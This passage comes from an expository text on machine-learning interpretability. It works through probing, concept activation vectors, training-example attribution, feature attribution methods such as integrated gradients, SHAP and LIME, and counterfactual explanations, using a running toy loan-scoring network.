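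Part of the large drop was damage from the removal itself. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the six tests. The original method needed 779 deletions to remove grammatical relations, and word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent. But 779 deletions in random directions lowered it further, to 4.7 per cent, so the test gave no evidence that BERT was using this information.

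Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activation of all the other classes to the average activation of that class. Deleting the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0 per cent. The other method, LEACE, lowered accuracy to 86.8 per cent. BERT therefore does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the drop to 7.1 per cent suggested. They did not repeat the tests on phrase boundaries.

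Even a method that changes little can remove too much when properties are correlated. Suppose missed payments are 20 percentage points more common in B's district than elsewhere, and the other credit factors are equally common. The average activations of the two groups then differ by 10 on the postcode unit and by 0.2 on the delinquency unit, so mean projection deletes a direction that is mostly postcode but includes some delinquency. This lowers B's delinquency activation from 1 to 0.8 and her score by 0.6. The score falls to −0.1, which turns her refusal into an approval, and an analyst could conclude that the bank refused her because of her postcode. Removing all information about the postcode requires altering the delinquency unit, because missed payments help to predict where someone lives.

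Canby, Davies and colleagues measured this trade-off in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They used separate probes to check whether an intervention had fully changed the target property and whether it had left another property alone. No method was reliable in every layer, but methods that changed a property to another value, such as singular to plural, were far more reliable than methods that removed it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) presents a newer method that, in the paper's own tests, completely changes the target property in the language models LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Those tests also rely on probes to identify what the altered activations contain.

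In newer networks, too, what a probe can read differs from what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that stood for the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe of Chameleon-7B was always right at all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not be used to identify layer 5, where interventions had the largest effect.

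The same can be true of parts of a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features. When they switched off features that the probe weighted heavily and that the model's answer was also sensitive to, 13 to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Switching off features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6 per cent, and switching off random features flipped 1 per cent. On statements not used to choose the features, the difference was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent.

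### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to connect a probe's direction to the network's output. The analyst collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, and a set of random examples. She trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer, and the vector v is the direction from the random examples towards the concept. For an input x with activations h(x), she then calculates

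S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v,

where f is the rest of the network and ∇f its slope with respect to the activations. This directional derivative gives the rate at which the output would rise if the activations moved slightly towards the concept. The class-wide score is the share of inputs in a class for which S(x) is positive. If it is 90 per cent for stripes and zebras, moving towards stripes would raise the zebra output for nine out of ten zebra pictures.

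The directional derivative applies to one input, while the class-wide score is a global description. In the loan network, the slope with respect to the three original hidden units and the postcode unit is (4, 3, 2.5, 0) for every applicant, because nothing non-linear follows the hidden layer. In deeper networks, the slope can vary between inputs.

For missed payments, with v = (0, 1, 0, 0), the derivative is 3. It is also 3 for an applicant who is like A but has never missed a payment, although missed payments cannot be a reason for her refusal. The derivative correctly shows that missed payments would make her score worse, but it doesn't show that the concept was present or contributed to her score.

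The method handles the inert postcode better than an ordinary probe does, because a vector v that points along the postcode unit has a derivative of 0. But if missed payments are more common in one district, v can tilt towards delinquency. With v = (0, 0.02, 0, 1), the derivative is 0.06 for everyone. The class-wide score counts only the sign, so postcode would score 100 per cent for refusals, the same as missed payments. An auditor who looked only at that score would not see that the derivative for missed payments is 50 times as large.

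### Explaining a decision by its training examples

The kernel classifier expresses each decision as a weighted sum over past cases. Yeh and colleagues, in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), obtain a sum of the same form for neural networks. Let zᵢ be the last hidden layer's activations for training example i and θ the weights from that layer to the score s = θ · z. Suppose training minimises the average loss L plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², with λ above 0, and stops where the slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero and solving for θ gives

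score(x) = Σ αᵢ (zᵢ · z(x)), with αᵢ = −(1 / 2λn) × ∂L/∂sᵢ,

where n is the number of training examples. Each example's share is its weight αᵢ times its similarity to the new case in the last hidden layer.

With the usual loss for predicting probabilities, the weight αᵢ is proportional to the actual outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted probability. Suppose the loan network was trained this way and one past customer had the same record as C. Her score of 1 means a default probability of 73 per cent. If she defaulted, her weight is proportional to 0.27 and she raises A's score. If she repaid, her weight is proportional to −0.73 and she lowers A's score by almost three times as much. Customers whose outcomes the network predicted badly therefore count for more than those it predicted well.

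The formula is exact under its conditions, but it only divides up the score of a trained network. It does not predict what the score would have been if a given customer had been left out of training. The 16 on/off applicants show that the two can differ widely. In the support vector table, the approved applicant with a short history, fully used cards and nothing else contributes −24 to A's result of 3. Subtracting her contribution gives 27, but fitting the classifier again to the other 15 applicants gives 2H + 2U − 3, which ignores missed payments and inquiries and gives A a result of 1.

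Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of leaving an example out. If M is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to all the network's weights, removing training example z changes the score for x by about

(1/n) × ∇score(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Training moves the weights against the slope of the loss, so the example pushed them in the direction −∇L(z), and removing it moves them in the opposite direction. M⁻¹ converts ∇L(z) into the change in the weights after retraining, and ∇score(x) converts that into a change in the applicant's score.

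A model with a single weight, which predicts the same default rate for everybody, illustrates the approximation. Suppose three of its five training customers defaulted. Trained on half the squared error, it predicts 0.6. For one of the defaulters, ∇L is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and M is 1, so the formula gives a change of −0.08 if the bank removes her from the training data. Retraining on the other four customers gives 0.5, an actual change of −0.1. With thousands of customers, the two figures would be almost identical.

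This assurance does not extend to deep networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. In practice, training may stop earlier, and retraining may lead to different weights. The direct check is to retrain without the example and compare the scores, preferably several times, because random choices in training also change the result.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that representer points are numerically more stable than influence functions but depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the entire model. In the experiments it describes, the two methods were equally good at finding mislabeled training examples, and the examples that representer points selected affected the model's performance more.

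The bank's developer can use a list of the customers who most influenced A's score to find wrong labels. If one of them was recorded as a defaulter by mistake, the developer can correct the record and retrain the model. A would learn little from the names of past customers, even if the bank could lawfully disclose them. Another lender might arrive at the same seven weights from entirely different customers. It would calculate A's score in the same way, but its list of influential customers would share no names with the first bank's.

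## Scores for each input

The bank could also explain A's refusal with an attribution, which assigns a number to each of the four entries in her application. But the network itself does not define each entry's share of the result. A's short credit history and high card use jointly added 4 points that can't be credited to either one alone, so the attribution must follow some convention for dividing those points between them.

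Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort the methods by the conventions they depend on. Many methods need a reference input to compare the applicant with. Some need a way to represent an absent feature, because a network built for four inputs can't run on three. Depending on the method, the analyst may also have to choose a path from the reference to the applicant, a neighbourhood of similar inputs, or a rule for passing amounts back through the layers. Each choice can change A's list even though the network and her application stay the same.

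The lists below give the inputs in the order U, H, D, I: card use, short credit history, missed payments, recent inquiries.

### The slope at the applicant's own record

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which gives input i the score

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output f changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For A, the gradients are the coefficients of her linear region, which are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. If she used one per cent less of her credit limit, her score would fall by 0.04.

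Everyone in that region has the same gradient. Gradient times input, φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies it by the applicant's own values. This leaves A's scores unchanged, because A's inputs are all 1, but B uses a quarter of her limit, so her score for card use drops from 4 to 1.

A's four numbers add up to 13.5, which matches neither her score of 3.5 nor the 9.5-point difference between her score and that of F, the applicant with all four inputs at 0. The total is too high because it counts one unit's 4 points twice, once for card use and once for credit history.

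A slope can also be tiny for an input that matters a lot, a problem known as gradient saturation. Suppose the analyst explains A's probability of default instead of the log-odds. At 97 per cent the probability curve is almost flat, and the slope for card use is only 0.11. Yet if her cards were unused, her probability would be 38 per cent. This is one reason to state which output an attribution explains, and Sarpong and Commey put that first on their ten-item checklist for reporting attributions.

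### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), reduces saturation by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. The analyst picks a reference x′ and moves from it to the applicant x in a straight line. Each input's score is the distance it travelled multiplied by its average slope on the way:

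φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With F as the reference, all four inputs rise together from 0 to 1. In the first half, H + U is below 1, so the first hidden unit is off and card use and credit history have a slope of 0. In the second half their slope is 4, so their average slope is 2. The other two inputs have constant slopes of 3 and 2.5. A's scores are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5.

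These numbers add up to 9.5, exactly the gap between A's score and F's. This property is called completeness:

Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

To prove this, let g(α) be the network's output at the fraction α of the way from the reference to the applicant. By the chain rule, its slope g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that g(1) − g(0), the gap between the two outputs, equals the sum of the scores.

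Software approximates the integral by computing the slope at typically 20 to 300 points, and completeness helps to show whether that was enough. With only five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the first unit is on at three of them. The scores become 2.4, 2.4, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 10.3 instead of the 9.5 that completeness requires.

### What completeness leaves open

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the model's output, so the 3 beside missed payments means 3 of the 9.5 points of log-odds between A and F. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each score, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a complete accounting of the change in output. If an applicant and the reference differ in only one input, completeness assigns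 the whole difference in output to that input.

When several inputs differ, completeness fixes only the total, so even a list that gave all 9.5 points to recent inquiries would satisfy it. Suppose the analyst raises card use from 0 to 1 first and then changes credit history. The first hidden unit stays off during the first step, so all 4 points go to credit history and the list is 0, 4, 3, 2.5. The opposite order gives 4, 0, 3, 2.5. Both lists add up to 9.5, as do the scores for any smooth enough path between the same endpoints. The straight line has the advantage of treating the two inputs alike, and this symmetry is one of the conditions mathematicians use to single it out.

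A score of 2 also does not mean that the output would fall by 2 without the input. Sarpong and Commey found a similar claim in published applied papers, that an attribution is the effect of raising the feature by one unit. In A's list, card use has a score of 2, but setting it to 0 lowers her total by 4 and reverses the refusal. Missed payments have a score of 3, but the lender would still refuse her without them. The only two inputs that could each have reversed the decision alone are therefore last in the list. A letter that presented the list as a ranking of what the refusal depended on would mislead her, even though every score is correct.

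### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, how to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. Here the players are the d inputs, N is the set of all of them, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

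where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. It amounts to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the output changes when i arrives, and taking the average.

A's four inputs can be introduced in 24 orders. If absent inputs take F's values, card use adds 4 in the 12 orders where it comes after credit history and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 2. Missed payments add 3 in every order. The four averages are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same scores that integrated gradients gave.

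Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for B. Along the straight line from F to B, credit history rises four times as much as card use, and the first hidden unit is on only for the last fifth. Integrated gradients therefore divide the unit's 1 point into 0.2 for card use and 0.8 for credit history. Shapley values switch each input from F's value to B's in a single step, and give card use and credit history 0.5 each. Both sets of scores add up to the 6.5-point difference between B and F.

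Lloyd Shapley proved that his formula for dividing a payoff among players is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games must be the same weighted sum of the shares in each game. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined a family of additive attribution methods and proved that only one member has all the properties they considered desirable. They called it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

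SHAP's list for A is unique only for a given v. An analyst who chooses a different meaning for absence gets a different unique list, so the proof doesn't entitle a bank to call SHAP's list the one true list for A. Calculating the scores exactly requires the network's output for every set of inputs. That is 16 sets for the loan network and more than a million for a network with 20 inputs, so analysts rely on estimates for larger networks.

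### Choosing whom to compare with

F has the best possible record on every input. E, the approved applicant who is like A but has unused cards, is a closer comparison. With E as the reference, A's Shapley values are 4, 0, 0, 0, and integrated gradients give the same values. The score for missed payments falls from 3 to 0 because A and E both have them, so they can't explain why the lender treated the two differently.

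The reference matters just as much for an approval. E was approved because she uses none of her credit, but comparing her with F gives card use a score of 0, since F uses none either. Comparing her with A gives it −4. In images, the same effect hides dark areas when the reference is a black picture, a common default. A black pixel matches the reference, so its integrated gradient is 0 even if it is part of a dark spot that led the network to flag a scan. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead. They also cite work in which a zero reference and an average one gave most features opposite signs.

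They consider this dependence acceptable as long as the analyst states the reference, because different questions call for different references. US lenders already make a similar choice when they pick the comparison group used to determine the principal reasons in a notice.

An analyst can also average over several references. Weighting F and E equally gives scores of 3, 1, 1.5 and 1.25 for A, which add up to 6.75, the average of the two gaps. The list is still complete, but an average of the two comparisons is harder to explain to A than either comparison alone.

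### Fitting a line around the applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes altered copies of an application and runs the network on each. In the simplest version for A, every copy keeps some of her entries and takes F's values for the rest. LIME then fits a linear surrogate to the outputs:

minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − b₀ − Σbᵢzᵢ]².

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps A's entry and 0 if it doesn't, and π(z) is the weight of that copy, which usually shrinks as the copy becomes less like A. The coefficients bᵢ are the attribution. LIME usually adds a penalty to keep the list short, but the loan network doesn't need one.

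If all 16 on/off copies count equally, the coefficients are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The coefficient for card use is 2 because card use adds 4 in the copies with a short credit history and 0 in the others, and the linear fit averages the two. If each replaced entry cuts a copy's weight to a third, that coefficient rises to 3. If each cuts the weight to a hundredth, it is 3.96, and it approaches 4 as the weight concentrates around A. The analyst chooses how local the fit is by setting how quickly the weights shrink, and can therefore get any coefficient for card use from 2 to 4.

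The surrogate can also give the wrong score for the applicant it is supposed to explain. With equal weights, its constant b₀ is −7, so it gives A a score of −7 + 9.5 = 2.5 instead of 3.5.

One particular set of weights makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. For a copy that keeps k of the d entries, the weight is

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from d. With four inputs, copies that keep one or three of A's entries weigh ¼ and copies that keep two weigh ⅛. The formula gives infinite weight to A and F themselves, which forces the line to match both exactly. The coefficients are again 2, 2, 3, 2.5, but now the constant is −6 and the surrogate gives A her true score. Lundberg and Lee called this method KernelSHAP. For large networks it fits the line to a sample of the copies and so returns an estimate.

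### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation has already given A's three hidden units 4, 3 and 2.5 points and the bias −6. It then divides each unit's points among that unit's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In the first unit, card use and credit history each contributed 1 and the constant contributed −1, for a total of 1. Card use and credit history therefore receive 4 points each, and the constant receives −4. The inputs end up with 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 points, the same as gradient times input. Adding the constant's −4 and the bias's −6 brings the total to 3.5.

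A different rule gives the constants nothing and divides A's 3.5 points among the inputs in proportion to what they sent. The inputs' scores are then 0.74, 0.74, 1.11 and 0.92. Under both rules, the relevance in every layer adds up to 3.5. This property is called conservation, and since both rules satisfy it, the analyst can't use it to choose between them.

The second rule also depends on how the bank's engineers wrote the network. Suppose they replace 3 × ReLU(D) with 3 × ReLU(D + 1) − 3. No applicant's score changes, because D is never negative. But the hidden unit now sends 6 points instead of 3, so A's list becomes 0.56, 0.56, 1.68, 0.70, and the share for missed payments rises by half. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values would not change, because they depend only on the network's output for each input, a property called implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*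 lists relevance propagation among the methods that lack this property, although Sarpong and Commey note that some relevance propagation rules have it for certain types of network.

Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps for image classifiers, stops partway back. It takes the channels of a late convolutional layer, each a grid of activations Aᵏ, and gives each channel a weight equal to its average slope over the Z positions in the grid:

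wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(position).

The map's value at each position is ReLU(ΣwₖAᵏ), and the software then stretches the map to cover the image. The ReLU removes evidence against the class, so a patient whose scan was flagged sees only the areas that counted towards flagging it.

The averaging can remove evidence in favour too. For example, if a layer has one channel and two positions, with activations 3 and 0 and slopes 2 and −2, the average slope is 0 and the map is blank, even though activation times slope at the first position is 6. A later method, HiResCAM, multiplies position by position and keeps the 6. Grad-CAM's numbers are not complete either, so its colours show roughly where to look, but not how many points each area added.

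### One refusal, several correct lists

The loan network has no grid for Grad-CAM to work on. The other methods gave A these answers:

| Method | U, H, D, I | The question, as A might ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | If this entry improved very slightly, how fast would my score fall? |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, compared with F | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | How do my entries share the 9.5 points between me and someone with a spotless record? |
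| Shapley values, compared with E | 4, 0, 0, 0 | Why did you refuse me and approve this other customer? |
| LIME, all copies equal | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Across every mixture of my record and a spotless one, how much does this entry add on average? |
| LIME, weight close to A | towards 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | How much does this entry add when nearly everything else stays as it is? |
| Relevance propagation, constants keep their share | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | How much did this entry put into the sum before the network subtracted its fixed amounts? |

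Each list of scores is correct for the question it was computed to answer. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an analyst can learn about the model from two methods' disagreement over a prediction only if both methods used the same reference, definition of absence, path and neighbourhood. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

The bank therefore has to say more than "Card use: 2" in a refusal letter to give A a claim she can check. It could write "Card use accounts for all 4 points between you and an approved customer with otherwise the same record", which an inspector can check by running the network on both records and subtracting one score from the other. Of the six questions, the one about E is also closest to what a refused applicant usually wants to know, though the bank could have given A a different answer by picking a different approved customer.

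### When inputs go together

Instead of a single reference, SHAP often uses the bank's customers as a group, and then absence can mean two things. Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing entries from customers picked at random, whatever is already known about the applicant:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

This is the same as calculating the values against each customer in turn and averaging. Conditional Shapley values fill in the missing entries only from customers who match the applicant on the entries in S:

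v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two definitions agree if the inputs are independent of one another, but they can differ otherwise, as with the inert postcode. Suppose half the bank's customers live in A's district, where 80 per cent have missed payments, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Missed payments add 3 points to a score, so their expected contribution is 1.5 points for a customer about whom nothing is known. Learning that she lives in A's district raises this to 2.4, and learning that she has missed payments raises it to 3.

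Under the conditional definition, the postcode contributes 0.9 if it is added before missed payments and 0 if it is added after, for an average of 0.45. Missed payments contribute 1.5 if added first and 0.6 if added second, for an average of 1.05. The marginal definition gives missed payments the full 1.5 and the postcode 0.

The conditional values measure how much an entry reveals about the score, and a postcode does reveal something. The marginal values measure how much the network added to the score because of that entry. A's letter is about the network's decision, so it should use the marginal values.

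One weakness of marginal values is that they can require the network's output for people who could not exist. Suppose a network takes in both the number of missed payments and the time since the last one. Mixing the entries of two customers can produce someone who has never missed a payment but missed one last month. The training data contained no such person, so the network's output for her is largely arbitrary, but it still counts in the average. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all purposes, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because marginal values involve impossible mixtures. A comparison with a real customer who differs in one entry, such as E, avoids the dispute because it involves no mixtures.

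A bank that says it used SHAP could mean more than one version of the method. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP with conditional expectations but in practice approximated these with marginal ones, which are easier to calculate.

### Credit for inputs unrelated to the outcome

Conditional values can credit an input that the network ignores. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object that attributions, including marginal values, can also credit an input that has no statistical link to the outcome the network predicts. They argue that people assume a feature marked as important is associated with the outcome, and that most uses of attributions depend on this being true. They call this requirement the statistical association property. The popular methods that fail it include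 gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP.

One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to allow for age in order to read it. To put numbers on this, suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model's output is the excess:

excess = pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age.

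A patient of 70 with a pressure of 145 has an excess of 10. If the baseline is a healthy patient of 40 with a pressure of 120 and an excess of 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give pressure a score of 25 and age a score of −15. These scores account for the whole difference of 10, but a doctor could conclude from them that being older protects against the disease, even though age is unrelated to it.

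Statisticians call an input like age a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the effect to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become linked once their common result is known. Age alone does not predict the disease, but among patients with a blood pressure of 145, a 30-year-old is more likely to be ill than a 70-year-old.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what each method does in a problem with two inputs, where only x₁ carries information about the outcome and x₂ shares some of its noise. The best possible linear model gives the inputs weights in the ratio

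w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂,

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, one of the settings in the paper, the useless-looking input gets slightly more weight than the informative one, with the opposite sign. In other settings its weight can be more than twice as large, so reading only the top of the list doesn't help. Conditional Shapley values, which take account of the correlation, credit the suppressor too, and its score then depends partly on the value of x₁.

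This matters to an auditor because a large score for a protected characteristic such as sex may mean either that the model is using sex to predict the outcome or that it is removing the effect of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues point out that the score doesn't show which. It also matters to anyone trying to change the outcome itself, since changing a suppressor may change the model's output while leaving the patient as ill, or the borrower as likely to default, as before.

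One can reply that the score for age is faithful to the model, because the formula does subtract half the patient's age. A score of 0 would misdescribe the calculation. Haufe and colleagues say that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but they argue that this information isn't enough for the purposes people use it for.

Much of the disagreement is about what "changing the age" means. If the patient gets ten years older, her normal pressure rises by 5, the model subtracts 5 more, and the output stays the same. If a clerk enters 50 instead of 70, her pressure stays at 145 and the excess rises from 10 to 20. The score for age is correct and useful for a patient or loan applicant looking for errors in her file, because she needs to know about the second kind of change, but a researcher studying what causes the disease needs a different method.

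Such methods exist, but they use the data as well as the model. One, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, age scores 0 because it is unrelated to the excess. Pattern gives every patient the same scores, so it is a global description. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a local version, which fits a linear surrogate around one case and then relates the inputs of nearby training cases to the surrogate's output. Relating them to the true outcomes instead would, according to the paper, "explain the task, not the model".

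Nobody knows how often suppressors distort attributions in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

The reply also works only for attributions that reflect the model. *Feature salience* (2026) tested image models with watermarks and changes in lightness, and found that attributions depended far more on low-level properties of the test images than on whether the added feature was informative. Those properties are the same whichever network processes the image, so a high score that comes from them is wrong about both the outcome and the model.

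## What would have changed the decision, and what guarantees it

A counterfactual explanation shows A what would have got her the loan, whereas an attribution only divides her score among her inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused him because he earned £30,000 a year and would have accepted him at £45,000. They proposed such statements as a way to explain a decision without conveying a model's internal workings, and the Court of Justice later suggested them too. A sufficient reason instead identifies entries in A's application that guaranteed the refusal, whatever the other entries had been.

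### Searching for the nearest approval

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. If x is her record, x′ the changed record, y′ the output she wants and d a measure of distance, the search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The analyst solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which the lender can offer as alternatives.

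For A, the target is 0, the highest score the lender approves. If d is the sum of squared changes, the search stops at a score of 0.61 with λ at 0.1, at 0.07 with λ at 1 and at 0.007 with λ at 10. All three are still refusals, because the distance term always keeps the solution slightly short of the target. The analyst has to aim a little below 0 and then run the network on the result.

The distance also decides which change A hears about. Squared distance makes one large change more expensive than several small ones, so the search lowers H and U to about 0.70, D to 0.78 and I to 0.81. Few people could act on that. Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up absolute changes instead, each divided by how much the feature usually varies:

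d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − xₖ′| / MADₖ.

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between customers' values for feature k and the median value. Minimizing the weighted distance tends to change only a few features. Suppose MADₖ is 0.4 for card use and 0.2 for the other three inputs. The weighted distance is then 0.875 / 0.4 = 2.2 for lowering U to 0.125 and 0.875 / 0.2 = 4.4 for lowering H to 0.125, so the letter names card use. A bank with the same network but customers who differ more in credit history than in card use could name credit history instead.

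Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view, because it reflects the lender's data rather than how hard a change would be for her. The formula also divides by zero if more than half of the customers have never missed a payment, because the median absolute deviation of D is then 0.

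### Keeping the changed record possible

Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the dataset coded as 0 or 1. They then fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and kept the closer solution. This time the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, because the distance did not adjust for exam scores covering a much wider range than grades. When they scaled the squared changes by each feature's spread, the search returned averages of 3.5 and 2.9 instead.

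The experiment also exposed a bias. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual includes only some of the factors a decision depended on. Barocas and colleagues worry that searching for easy changes may hide the traits that nobody can change and leave a person believing that she controlled the outcome. A letter to A about card use would likewise hide that her short credit history was just as decisive.

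For images, a nearby counterfactual may differ from the original so little that people barely notice, if they can see the change at all. The same search methods produce adversarial perturbations, which are tiny alterations that change a classifier's answer. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient that its software would not have flagged her scan if certain pixels had been slightly darker, but she would learn nothing about her health from this.

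An analyst can exclude some useless answers by restricting x′ to records that the person could have. Yes-or-no entries must be either yes or no, age cannot fall, and a credit history can lengthen only with time. If A needs the loan this month, the search has to leave H at 1.

### What a single run proves

Running the network on the changed input shows whether a counterfactual is true of that network. One run is enough to check the claim that the lender would have approved A if U had been 0.125 and everything else had stayed the same. This check doesn't require a convention for dividing up the 4 points that card use and credit history jointly add.

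The analyst must run the network itself, not a surrogate. The hard-margin classifier 4H + 4U + 2D + 2I − 9 matched all 16 on/off decisions, but it would approve applicant A with U at 0.25. That record is the same as applicant B's, and the lender refused B.

One run of the search does not prove that the change it finds is the smallest that would have worked, since it may have stopped at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. It also does not rule out other changes. The lender would also have approved A if H alone had been 0, or if D and I had both been 0. Changing only D or only I leaves her with a score of 0.5 or 1, which is not enough. She therefore has three sets of entries she could change, none of which includes an unnecessary entry: U alone, H alone, or D and I together.

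### From a changed input to something a person can do

An applicant who acts to change one input may change others too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who needs a higher income to qualify for credit and takes a better-paid job. His income rises, but his length of employment resets to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. A smaller raise in his old job might have been enough.

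The same can happen to applicant C, who is like A but has no recent inquiries. Her score is 1, and the lender would approve her if she used three quarters of her credit limit. To lower her use to that level, she gets a second card from another lender, which raises her total limit. U falls to 0.75, but the application adds an inquiry to her file. If that raises I to 1, her score is 3 + 3 + 2.5 − 6 = 2.5, up from 1. The first lender's statement about card use was true with everything else held the same, but she did not know that this included inquiries.

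Barocas and colleagues point out several other gaps between a true counterfactual and good advice:

- A model may not improve steadily in the recommended direction. It could favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that someone who overshoots does worse.
- The outcome may not be a plain yes or no. A change that earns a loan at a high interest rate may be useless to a borrower who would accept only a low one, and a lender could choose to explain the rate that suits its profits.
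- The cheapest change for one person may be impossible for another, or may harm her in a part of her life that the lender knows nothing about.

To choose the best advice for A, the bank would have to learn about her health, family and plans, which Barocas and colleagues regard as a serious invasion of privacy. The bank could instead offer her several counterfactuals and let her choose, but each one reveals more about the model, so companies may be unwilling to provide many.

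### When the bank retrains the network

Lenders routinely retrain credit models. This can become necessary after a recession, or when many applicants follow earlier explanations and their behaviour changes the data. Suppose retraining changes the loan network's constant from −6 to −5.5. Meanwhile, A has reduced her card use to an eighth of her limit, as the letter suggested. Her score is now 0.5 + 3 + 2.5 − 5.5 = 0.5, and the bank refuses her again.

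The letter correctly explained the old refusal, but it could not guarantee a future approval. A margin would have helped, since the new network would have given A a score of exactly 0, an approval, if she had paid off her cards completely. A bigger change in the model could have reversed that approval too. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal remedy, which is to treat the counterfactual as a promise that an applicant who makes the recommended changes will get the loan, whatever the current model's output. The bank would then bear the risk of changes in the economy, and would probably choose its counterfactuals more cautiously.

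### Reasons that guarantee the refusal

A set S of A's entries is a sufficient reason if the network makes the same decision for every record x′ that agrees with hers on S:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ⟹ decision(x′) = decision(x).

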